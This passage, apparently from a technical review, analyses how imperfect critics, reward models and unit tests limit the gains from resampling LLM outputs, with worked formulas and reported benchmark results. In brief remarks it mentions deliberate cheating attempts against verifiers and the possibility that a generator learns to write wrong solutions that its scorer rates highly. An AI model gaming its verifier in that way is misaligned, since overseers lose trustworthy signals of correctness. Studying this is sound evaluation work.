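The HumanEval programs came from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, so the result is a new analysis of older data. Iyengar presents it as a replication of their finding, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, which moves in the opposite direction. They found that, among programs that had passed the original tests, the share that were wrong was higher for weaker generators.

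Both results can be true because weak generators write many more wrong programs. The table applies Iyengar's two false acceptance rates to 10,000 programs from each of two hypothetical generators, one right 10% of the time and the other 90%. It assumes that every correct program passes.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
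| Wrong programs that pass | 135 (1.5%) | 310 (31%) |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 135 of 1,135, or 12% | 310 of 9,310, or 3% |

The strong generator is still the better choice because fewer of its accepted programs are wrong, even though its tests catch a much smaller share of its errors. The weak generator's 12% also limits what resampling can achieve, as the next section explains.

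### Reward models and the acceptance threshold

Developers who use a reward model choose the score above which to accept a solution. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from two generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, on 500 mathematics problems. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With separate thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give.

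The larger generator's mistakes were harder to catch because the reward models gave its answers higher scores overall, whether they were right or wrong. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.50, a reward model accepts 90% of the smaller generator's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the larger generator's scores are all 0.10 higher, the reward model might accept 96% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would bring the rates back to 90% and 30%.

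This is encouraging, but the experiment compared only two generators from one family. If the difference in strength were larger, no threshold might separate some errors from correct work.

It is unclear whether resetting a threshold would help written critics as much. The critics that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted slightly more correct solutions and many more wrong ones as generators improved, which could mean that the critics became more lenient overall. However, the decline in surface errors suggests that the mistakes also became harder to find. Yes-or-no verdicts can't distinguish the two explanations. A developer could test whether resetting helps by giving each solution a score, either by asking the critic for a number or by taking the share of repeated verdicts that accept the solution, and then setting a threshold for each generator.

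### Measuring the critic again after a change of generator

Iyengar concludes that developers should re-measure a verifier whenever the generator changes. For example, suppose a developer uses the critic from the first section, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and catches 75% of wrong ones. The developer then replaces a generator that is right 40% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time, and the critic catches only 40% of the new generator's errors.

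| | Old generator | New generator, as the developer expects | New generator, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Correct after filtering | 71% | 89% | 78% |

The new system is better than the old one, but 22% of its accepted solutions are wrong, twice the 11% the developer expects. The critic also raises accuracy by only 8 points, compared with 31 before.

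As in the original pilot, the solutions have to come from the generator in use, so labelled solutions from the previous generator can't be reused. Han warns that a critic can do well on other errors and still miss the kind its generator tends to make. A model should count as a new generator after a version update or a change that makes it reason for longer or check its work.

With a scoring verifier, the developer first resets the threshold, which requires only correct solutions from the new generator. The developer sorts these by score and sets the threshold so that the desired share passes. Measuring the catch rate at that threshold also requires a sample of wrong solutions. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so if too many wrong programs pass, the developer has to write more tests, especially for unusual inputs.

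Each new measurement requires more labelled solutions as generators improve, because wrong solutions become rarer. Finding 200 wrong solutions takes about 330 labelled solutions from a generator that is wrong 60% of the time, but 4,000 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. Without an answer key, the labellers also have to recognise errors that the critic misses, which is why it is difficult to oversee a model stronger than its critic.

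## Calculating what a filter does to final accuracy

A developer who knows the generator's solve rate and the critic's two acceptance rates can calculate the filtered system's accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that most studies of picking the best of many samples assume an accurate verifier, which developers rarely have. With an inaccurate verifier, drawing more samples raises accuracy only up to a limit, which can be low.

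### The success formula

Suppose a generator solves a task with probability p on each try. The critic accepts a correct solution with probability t, the true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. Then for each sample:

- The critic accepts it and it is correct with probability a = tp.
- The critic accepts it, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).
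- The critic rejects it with probability 1 − s.

The system draws N samples and submits one of the accepted solutions at random. If the critic accepts none, the task counts as a failure. Iyengar shows that picking at random is the same as shuffling the samples and submitting the first one the critic accepts. That solution is correct with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it. The chance that the critic accepts at least one of the N samples is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying the two gives

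verified success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and verified success rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling.

The ceiling is easier to work out in odds, meaning the number of correct solutions for each wrong one. The critic keeps a share t of the correct solutions and a share f of the wrong ones, so

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × t/f.

This example uses a generator with a solve rate of 40% and two critics. The lenient critic accepts 93% of correct solutions and 51% of wrong ones. These rates are close to what Iyengar found by treating a random choice among eight language-model judges as one critic, which accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones on a set of 500 competition problems. The strict critic's rates are invented: it accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones.

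The odds before filtering are 0.40/0.60, or 2 to 3. The lenient critic multiplies them by 0.93/0.51, or about 1.8, which gives a ceiling of 55%. The strict critic multiplies them by 9, which gives odds of 6 to 1 and a ceiling of 86%. The table also shows a harder task, which the generator solves 5% of the time.

| Samples | Solve rate 40%, lenient | Solve rate 40%, strict | Solve rate 5%, lenient | Solve rate 5%, strict |
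|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 54% | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| 16 | 55% | 86% | 9% | 29% |
| Ceiling | 55% | 86% | 9% | 32% |

With the lenient critic, taking more than four samples improves accuracy very little. The strict critic gives slightly lower accuracy at first because it rejects more correct solutions, but by the fourth sample its accuracy is 22 points higher.

On the harder task, two thirds of the solutions that even the strict critic accepts are wrong, because there are 19 wrong solutions for every correct one and the critic accepts a tenth of the wrong ones. For a ceiling of 90% on this task, t/f would have to be 171, so a critic that accepts 90% of correct solutions could accept only about one in 190 wrong ones. On the easier task, it could accept one in 15.

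Lowering f usually raises the ceiling more than raising t does. If the strict critic accepted every correct solution instead of 90% of them, t/f would rise from 9 to 10, but halving its false acceptances would raise it to 18. A low true acceptance rate mostly means the system needs more samples to reach its ceiling. A critic that accepts 45% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones has the same 86% ceiling as the strict critic, but its accuracy with four samples is only 52%.

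### When the critic rejects everything

Filtering a single sample lowers success in the table because a rejection counts as a failure. The critic discards some correct solutions and can't replace wrong ones, so success falls from p to tp. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a critic filtered its only attempt.

The result changes if the system still submits an answer when the critic rejects every solution. It could submit one of the rejected solutions at random, or draw a new solution and submit it unchecked. The table shows the effect of each choice with the strict critic and a solve rate of 40%.

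| What the system does if the critic rejects all N samples | N = 1 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Submits nothing, which counts as a failure | 36% | 76% |
| Submits a rejected solution | 40% | 77% |
| Draws a new solution and submits it unchecked | 59% | 81% |

When N = 1, submitting the rejected solution undoes the filter. Submitting a new solution is better because it is correct 40% of the time, compared with 7% for solutions the strict critic rejects. This gives 59% accuracy but requires an extra sample, so the fair comparison is with filtering two samples, which gives 57%.

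If the system may decline to answer, a developer needs to know how often it answers and how often those answers are correct. With one sample, the strict critic lets the system answer 42% of the time, and 86% of those answers are correct. The lenient critic lets it answer 68% of the time, and 55% of those answers are correct. On a single task, drawing more samples makes the system answer more often without changing the accuracy of its answers.

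The value of declining to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong one −c, and no answer 0. Submitting one unfiltered solution scores 0.40 − 0.60c on average, and filtering it with the strict critic scores 0.36 − 0.06c. The strict critic therefore improves the average score once c exceeds about 0.07, and the lenient critic does so once c exceeds about 0.10. Either critic is worth using on a single sample if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good.

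### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one task at a time, so for a set of tasks, a developer has to calculate success on each and then average the results. Putting the average solve rate into the formula instead usually overestimates success.

Suppose the generator solves half the tasks 75% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, so its average accuracy is still 40%.

| | Every task at 40% | Half at 75%, half at 5% |
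|---|---|---|
| Strict critic, 1 sample | 36% | 36% |
| Strict critic, 4 samples | 76% | 55% |
| Strict critic, ceiling | 86% | 64% |
| Lenient critic, 4 samples | 54% | 46% |
| Lenient critic, ceiling | 55% | 47% |

The ceiling falls because accuracy on the easy tasks has little room to improve, while most of the accepted solutions to the hard tasks are still wrong. A developer could miss this by counting accepted solutions across the whole test set. In the mixed set, 86% of the solutions the strict critic accepts are correct, the same as when every task is equally hard. But the critic accepts five times as many solutions to the easy tasks as to the hard ones, so the 86% mostly reflects the easy tasks. A system that must submit one answer per task will be right at most 64% of the time.

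Problems in real benchmarks vary in difficulty at least as much. On a sample of 128 problems from MATH, a competition-mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar used each problem's own solve rate and got 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

The tasks that remain after several rejections are also harder than average. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) describes how, with a perfect verifier, the weight of tasks with solve rate p shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)^n after n failed attempts. With an imperfect critic, the chance of rejection, 1 − s, replaces 1 − p. In the mixed set, the strict critic rejects 30% of solutions to easy tasks and 86% of solutions to hard ones. After four rejections, more than 98% of the remaining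 tasks are hard. A solution that the critic accepts on the fifth try is correct 37% of the time, compared with 86% on the first.

This matters when many tasks share one budget. Meir and colleagues prove that a system with no information about which tasks are easier gains most per attempt by trying each unsolved task once before retrying any. The result holds for any critic whose true acceptance rate is higher than its false acceptance rate. A system that can tell from past runs which tasks are easier can do better, but only with an accurate critic. In Bae (2026), *Give Up to Get More*, such information raised the share of tasks solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%, but the gain almost disappeared at a false acceptance rate of 5%. On a task with a solve rate of 1%, a critic that accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones limits final accuracy to 17%.

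The critic's rates can also vary between tasks. Iyengar found that a critic of software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Giving each issue its own rates cut the error in forecasts of final success from 5.4 percentage points to 2.7.

The formula assumes that samples for the same task are independent once the task's own rates are known. It doesn't assume this of samples from different tasks, since one failure on a hard task makes another failure on that task likely. Suppose a generator usually adds the leak to the pump in the tank problem from the first section, and the critic usually misses that mistake. The false acceptance rate on this problem is then close to 1, even if the critic's average over all problems is 10%, and filtering barely helps. The independence assumption fails if the generator sees its earlier attempts while writing new ones. Iyengar also warns that near-duplicate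 answers may bias the forecasts, especially when N is large.

### Submitting the highest-scoring solution

Some systems submit the highest-scoring solution instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. As the number of samples grows, their accuracy approaches the share of solutions at the very top of the score range that are correct.

In this hypothetical example, two critics sort the same 100 solutions, 40 of them correct, into three score bands. Each cell gives the number of correct solutions, then the number of wrong ones.

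| Score | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| Medium | 26 / 5 | 32 / 3 |
| Low | 4 / 54 | 4 / 54 |

If the system accepts every solution scored medium or high, both critics have the same rates as the strict critic and the same 86% ceiling. They differ in how often they give the highest score to a wrong solution, perhaps one that is unusually fluent. The next table shows how often the system is right if it submits the highest-scored solution, breaking ties at random.

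| Samples | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 78% | 73% |
| 8 | 87% | 75% |
| 16 | 90% | 68% |
| 64 | 91% | 57% |

With critic A, the system does better than random choice among the accepted solutions. With critic B, accuracy rises at first because more samples make it less likely that every score is low. It then falls because the samples become more likely to include a wrong solution that critic B rates highly. Cobbe and colleagues saw this pattern in the experiment described in the first section, where accuracy declined beyond 400 samples.

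A developer couldn't predict the decline from Critic B's two acceptance rates. The pilot has to count correct and wrong solutions separately near the top of the range, where there may be few of either. Results can also differ between subjects. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. Submitting the top-scored answer beat filtering by judges on competition mathematics but did worse than a single judge call on graduate-level science questions.

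### Whether a weak model can match a strong one

Filtering can raise a generator's accuracy from 40% to 86%, but Stroebl and colleagues argue that an imperfect verifier limits how well many samples from a cheap, weak model can replace an expensive, strong one. However many samples the weak model generates, its final accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. It therefore can't match a strong model that is right more often than that on a single attempt.

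For tasks of equal difficulty, the odds form implies that the weak model can overtake the strong one if and only if t/f is greater than the strong model's odds divided by the weak model's. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, six times the odds of a model that is right 40% of the time, so t/f must be greater than 6. The strict critic has a ratio of 9, and with it the weak model slightly exceeds 80% using five samples. The lenient critic's ratio of 1.8 is too low for the weak model to overtake the strong one.

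Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests as the verifier and the larger test sets from the previous section as the ground truth. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They then estimated the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited samples. In many cases, this estimate was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

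A subset of tasks with poor tests causes most of the effect, so better tests would narrow the gap. However, the main estimates leave out tasks on which a model never passed the original tests. Those tasks are probably hard, so leaving them out probably makes the weaker models look better than they are.

#### The cost of accepting wrong programs

The team also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. There was no penalty for computation. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown.

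A simplified model in the same paper helps to explain this result. It uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves 58% of the tasks 87% of the time and the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With 1,000 tasks, and a system that submits the first program to pass, these figures give:

| Attempt | Tasks still without a passing program | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass |
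|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 |

By the third attempt, most of the easy tasks are done, and more wrong programs pass than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the system shouldn't try at all. If wrong programs do no harm, each further attempt helps a little, but accuracy never rises above 72%.

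Measured results varied more than this simple model predicts. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose slowly with the number of attempts, so it was worth making many more attempts when wrong programs did little harm. The team could not explain the difference.

#### Where the argument doesn't apply

Stroebl and colleagues' limit disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, which is nearly true of a proof checker such as Lean. With such a verifier, any generator that sometimes succeeds would reach 100% with enough samples, and false rejections would only mean that more samples are needed. The limit may also be too high to matter, as with the strict critic above, or a selector may do better than random choice among accepted solutions, as critic A does. Stroebl and colleagues did not test whether weak models could catch up by revising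 programs that had already passed or by writing more varied ones.

The comparison is also between a filtered weak model and an unfiltered strong one. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the strict critic filters its work at the same rates, its ceiling is 97%, compared with 86% for the weak model. The lead would be smaller if the critic missed a larger share of the strong model's mistakes than of the weak model's, as critics often do (see the previous section).

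Brown and colleagues report cases in which a weaker model did outperform stronger ones. On the software bugs mentioned in the first section, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. However, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select attempts and to judge whether they were correct. A wrong patch that passed the tests therefore counted as a success, and extra attempts gave DeepSeek more chances to produce one. Stroebl and colleagues could measure false acceptances only because they had a second, more thorough set of tests.

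### Coverage and selection

Coverage can greatly overstate how useful repeated sampling is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on MATH, as described in the first section, but Iyengar found that majority voting over samples from the same model stayed near 43%.

The vote stops improving because, with enough samples, it settles on the model's most common answer to each problem. Its accuracy approaches the share of problems where that answer is right. One correct solution among thousands raises coverage but almost never changes the vote. An answer that only 40% of solutions give can still win if the other 60% are spread over many answers.

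A critic can pick out a correct answer that isn't the most common one if the solution contains evidence that the answer is correct. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 solutions with correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written for grade-school problems. Over 90% used sound reasoning. Of the 15 from the hardest problems, which the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were sound and three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. So rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, at least on easy material.

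Iyengar shows that a critic's false acceptances reduce verified success by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the false acceptance rate, so a developer can quickly estimate the maximum loss. With a false acceptance rate of 0.1% and 20 samples, the loss is at most two percentage points. With a rate of 10%, the bound is useless at ten samples because it reaches 100 percentage points.

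Hardly any critic is accurate enough to pick out the rarest correct solutions. If the generator solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 10,000 samples will almost certainly include a correct solution, but filtering with the strict critic gives a final accuracy of at most 0.9%. A critic that accepts 90% of correct solutions would have to accept fewer than one in 1,100 wrong ones to give an even chance of submitting a correct solution. GPT-5 accepted about one in 16 flawed solutions on Hard2Verify.

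## How many samples to draw, how strictly to filter and how often to ask

A filtering pipeline has three settings: how many solutions the generator writes, how high a solution must score to pass, and how many verdicts the critic gives on each one. With a fixed amount of compute, generating more solutions leaves less for verdicts, and the best threshold depends on the number of solutions. A developer also has to check that the result beats majority voting, which needs no critic.

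### How strictly to filter

Iyengar measured the effect of strictness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An open coding agent made at least 22 attempts at each of 492 issues, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. A planner that chose settings from pilot data used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Its choices came within 0.33 percentage points of the best available on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points.

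An invented example shows why the best threshold rises with the number of attempts. On each attempt, the agent has a 32.5% chance of solving any given issue. At the lenient threshold, the critic accepts 95% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones. At the strict threshold, it accepts 60% and 10%. If the critic accepts none of the patches for an issue, the system fails that issue.

| Attempts | No filter | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
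|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 34% |
| 4 | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 8 | 33% | 53% | 68% |

With only one or two attempts, the strict threshold too often rejects every patch, leaving nothing to submit. The critic usually accepts at least one of eight attempts, so the result then depends on how many of the accepted patches are wrong. A simple majority vote can't replace the critic here, because two correct patches rarely match word for word.

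The calculation assumes that false rejections are spread evenly over tasks, but they can be concentrated in a few. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 19 models wrote to check solutions to agent tasks. The test used 4,993 solutions to 222 tasks, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. Every model's programs were worse at accepting correct solutions (21–70%) than at rejecting wrong ones (79–96%). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, accepting 67% of correct solutions and rejecting 95% of wrong ones.

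In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were tested on. For example, one task was to submit a credit-card application for a customer. Astra's program listed the tools a solution could use but left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. Astra had submitted the program before it had passed any correct solution.

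Drawing more samples can't make up for this kind of rejection. The table compares two hypothetical critics, using a generator that solves each task 40% of the time. On average, both critics accept two thirds of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones.

| | 4 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts two thirds of correct solutions on every task | 68% | 90% |
| Critic accepts every correct solution on two thirds of tasks, and nothing on the rest | 54% | 60% |

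These were programs written for one task each, so the rates don't carry over to critics that read solutions. But a critic that first solves the problem itself and gets it wrong can also reject every correct solution. A developer should therefore count the pilot tasks on which no correct solution passes, and have the system fall back on a majority vote when the critic rejects every solution.

The right strictness also depends on whether the user needs a correct answer or a sound derivation. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, GPT-5.4 judged whether each derivation followed from the given facts. It approved 12 of 195 traces with correct answers and none of 195 with wrong ones. A filter that accepted only approved traces would have removed every wrong answer, but it would have kept only about one in 16 correct ones. Many of the rejected derivations may have been unsound,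 as discussed in the section on testing critics, so such a filter may suit a user who needs a proof, but it is far too strict for one who needs only the answer.

GPT-5.4's verdicts were also little help in choosing between answers. When the study paired each correct-answer trace with a wrong-answer one, the correct-answer trace got the better verdict in 16 pairs and the worse verdict in 2, and the other 177 pairs were ties. In a separate test, a critic that judged the answers preferred the correct one in 85 of 125 pairs, with 26 ties, or 78.4% if each tie counts as half.

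### How often to ask for a verdict

Asking a critic about a solution several times and taking the majority verdict makes the final verdict more likely to be the one the critic gives most often. This helps if the critic usually rejects wrong solutions, but can do harm if there are many wrong solutions that it usually accepts.

Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let Tₖ be the share of correct solutions that a majority of k verdicts accepts, and Fₖ the share of wrong ones. On a given task, k verdicts lower the precision ceiling compared with one verdict if and only if

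Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Voting does harm if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, but a rise in false acceptances alone isn't enough.

Take a task that the generator solves 40% of the time. For 60% of the wrong solutions, each verdict has a 75% chance of being "accept", and for the rest the chance is 5%. One verdict therefore accepts 47% of wrong solutions, while a majority of very many verdicts accepts 60%. The effect on the ceiling depends on how the critic treats correct solutions:

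| Verdicts on correct solutions | True acceptance rate, one verdict | Many verdicts | Ceiling, one verdict | Many verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts 90% of them and always rejects the rest | 90% | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Has a 60% chance of accepting each one | 60% | 100% | 46% | 53% |

Iyengar then tested the condition on solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the eight language-model judges from the previous section and drawing one at random for each verdict. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed, and final success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

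The extra verdicts helped so little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, each accepting half of the wrong answers, only about 14% would have been accepted by that many.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 solutions per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

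These gains don't account for the compute needed to produce the additional verdicts. They also come from a panel of different models, so they don't show the effect of running one critic nine times. One model's repeated verdicts would probably share even more errors.

A developer can predict the effect from a pilot, but only by calculating it separately for each task. When Iyengar averaged the judges' acceptance rates over all GPQA questions and put the averages into the formula, it predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, which were two to three times too large. The judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty, which the averages did not reflect. Predictions based on each pilot question's own solutions and verdicts were almost exactly right, at 1.2, 3.3 and 4.6 points.

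### Dividing a budget between samples and verdicts

If a verdict takes as much compute as a solution, a budget of 64 outputs allows 32 solutions with one verdict each, 16 with three each, or 6 with nine each. In *When to Solve, When to Verify*, Singhi and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the best divisions they found and concluded that the number of solutions should grow as the compute budget to the power 0.57, and the number of verdicts per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times the budget would draw about 14 times as many solutions and collect about six times as many verdicts on each.

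Iyengar compared an adapted version of this rule, and several simpler ones, with a planner called SPLIT. The planner works in four steps:

1. It takes a labelled pilot, usually of 32 solutions per task, with the verifier's verdicts.
2. It estimates how solve rates and acceptance rates vary between tasks, and how far different models fail on the same tasks.
3. It uses the success formula to predict the result of each combination of generator, number of samples and number of verdicts or threshold that fits the budget.
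4. It picks the combination with the highest prediction.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost, averaged over budgets, compared with the best choice in hindsight. It gives the loss for each method's best and worst settings. CodeContests is a set of competitive-programming problems.

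| Method | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest generator | 0.9 (CodeContests) | 12.7 (MATH) |
| Adapted rule from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 (MATH-500) | 11.95 (MATH) |
| One verdict per solution | 0.1 (MATH-500) | 2.6 (GPQA) |
| Nine verdicts per solution | 1.7 (MATH-500) | 3.8 (GPQA) |
| SPLIT, best version for each setting | 0.02 (GPQA) | 0.8 (CodeContests) |

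With the same compute budget, always using nine verdicts per solution did worse on GPQA than always using one, because it left too few solutions. Nine verdicts do help when the number of solutions stays the same. The best number on GPQA for a given budget was often between one and nine, and it varied with the budget.

The losses of about 12 points on MATH exaggerate the weakness of the first two rules. The smallest budgets didn't cover a single sample from the 70-billion-parameter model, so these rules produced no answers. A developer would use the smaller model there, as the planner did. Singhi and colleagues also studied one generator at a time, so their rule was not designed to choose between models. On CodeContests with real tests, the planner led the strongest generator by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

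The planner's results depend on which version a developer uses. On the software issues, a version that assumed the same acceptance rates for every issue lost 2.4 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold. A version that picked its assumptions automatically lost 0.6 points. The main lesson is therefore to test a few settings on labelled tasks, which a developer can do without SPLIT.

#### Stopping early and mixing generators

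A system that submits a random accepted solution can stop working on a task as soon as the critic accepts one, since picking at random is no better than taking the first. In a simulation on CodeContests, stopping early gave about the same success while using 5–25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks added 0.56 points on average.

Adding a second generator helps less than you would expect from its accuracy, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points on MATH, but would have gained about 5 if the two models had failed independently.

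### Voting and picking the top score

A system with several solutions to a problem can take a majority vote, submit the highest-scoring one, or take a weighted vote in which high-scoring solutions count for more. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* compared all three on the same solutions to 441 hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, and a verifier trained from the same base model scored each one by estimating the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives percentages of problems.

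| Samples | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 30.8 | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 60.3 |
| 16 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 68.9 |

With 16 samples, picking the answer with the top verifier score reached 36.5% accuracy. The verifier added three to four points over a plain majority vote, and most of that gain came within the first four samples. Going from 8 to 16 samples produced at least one correct answer for another 8.6% of problems, but final accuracy barely rose. By the study's count, the extra samples changed the weighted vote from wrong to right on 42 problems and from right to wrong on 39.

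The best method depended on how many of the 16 samples were correct:

| Correct samples | Majority vote | Top score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 69.9% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

A correct answer that appears in only one or two samples loses any kind of vote. Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score can still select it, but rarely did. A verifier that ranked solutions at random would have been right 6% of the time when one sample was correct and 12.5% when two were.

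A better generator helped more than extra samples. On a separate set of 184 problems, eight samples from Qwen3-8B beat 16 from an older model by 7.1 points after the weighted vote. Doubling Qwen3-8B's samples to 16 added 1.9 points.

#### How top scores favour the scorer's mistakes

Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions can favour wrong ones that the scorer overrates, as with critic B in the previous section. If one wrong solution in a hundred scores higher than any correct one, a pool of 16 wrong solutions has a 15% chance of containing at least one of these, and a pool of 256 has a 92% chance.

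In the geometry study, one method scored each solution by the average probability the generator gave to its own words and picked the highest. With 16 samples, this was 8.3 points worse than majority voting on one set of solutions and 11.7 points worse on another, because the top-scoring solutions were often short and confident rather than correct. The trained verifier avoided losses that large, but it still gave a wrong solution the top score on almost half of the problems that had both correct and wrong solutions.

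These results don't separate solutions that exploit a weakness in the scorer from ordinary ranking errors. The generator was also trained on correct solutions chosen partly for their high verifier scores. This may have taught it to write solutions that a verifier rates highly, even when the answer is wrong.

Iyengar found large differences between subjects. Picking the answer with the top combined score reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for filtering by judges, but only about 43% on GPQA, compared with 46–49% for a single verdict. On the software issues, picking the top-scored patch beat filtering at every threshold once there were at least two attempts. A developer therefore has to test top-score selection on the intended task, with as many samples as the finished system will use.

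### A small critic for table-reading errors

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, tested a critic in a complete pipeline. The critic looks only for misquoted table data and omissions of relevant data. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on errors that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had labelled in Qwen3-8B's answers. Training raised the model's F1 on a balanced test set from 69.5% to 78.2%.

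The pipeline filters parts of a solution instead of whole solutions. It splits the generator's trace wherever the model writes "Wait", and the critic reads one segment at a time. If the critic finds an error, the generator rewrites that segment, up to eight times, before it continues. This takes less compute than discarding the whole trace, and it keeps an early misreading from affecting later segments.

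The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results on three sets of questions about tables. The "stronger critic" is Sonnet 3.7, which also received the correct answer to each question.

| Questions | Accuracy without a critic | Gain with the 4B critic | Gain with the stronger critic | Traces with a table error, before and after the 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ (Wikipedia tables) | 77.1% | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 14.0% → 10.1% |
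| TableBench | 77.5% | 1.0 points | 1.8 points | 10.6% → 9.3% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 63.2% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 33.6% → 31.2% |

The small critic reduced table errors more than it raised accuracy because many of the errors didn't affect the answer. On WTQ, 47% of the traces with a table error still had the right answer. Only about 7.5% of all traces had both a table error and a wrong answer, so repairing them all could have added at most about 7.5 points. Sonnet had the answers and still added only 1.8 points, which suggests that finding the errors isn't the only difficulty. The new segment may also be wrong, or the model may make a different mistake later.

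Weaker generators gained more. The 4B critic raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation by 3.1 to 6.9 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared Sonnet's filtering with majority voting. For each question they drew eight complete answers and kept those with the fewest table errors. They looked mainly at questions where some of the eight contained a table error and others didn't, which is where such a critic can help most. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

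| Questions | Average answer | Filter only | Majority vote only | Filter, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | 64.6% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| TableBench | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| FinQA | 54.6% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

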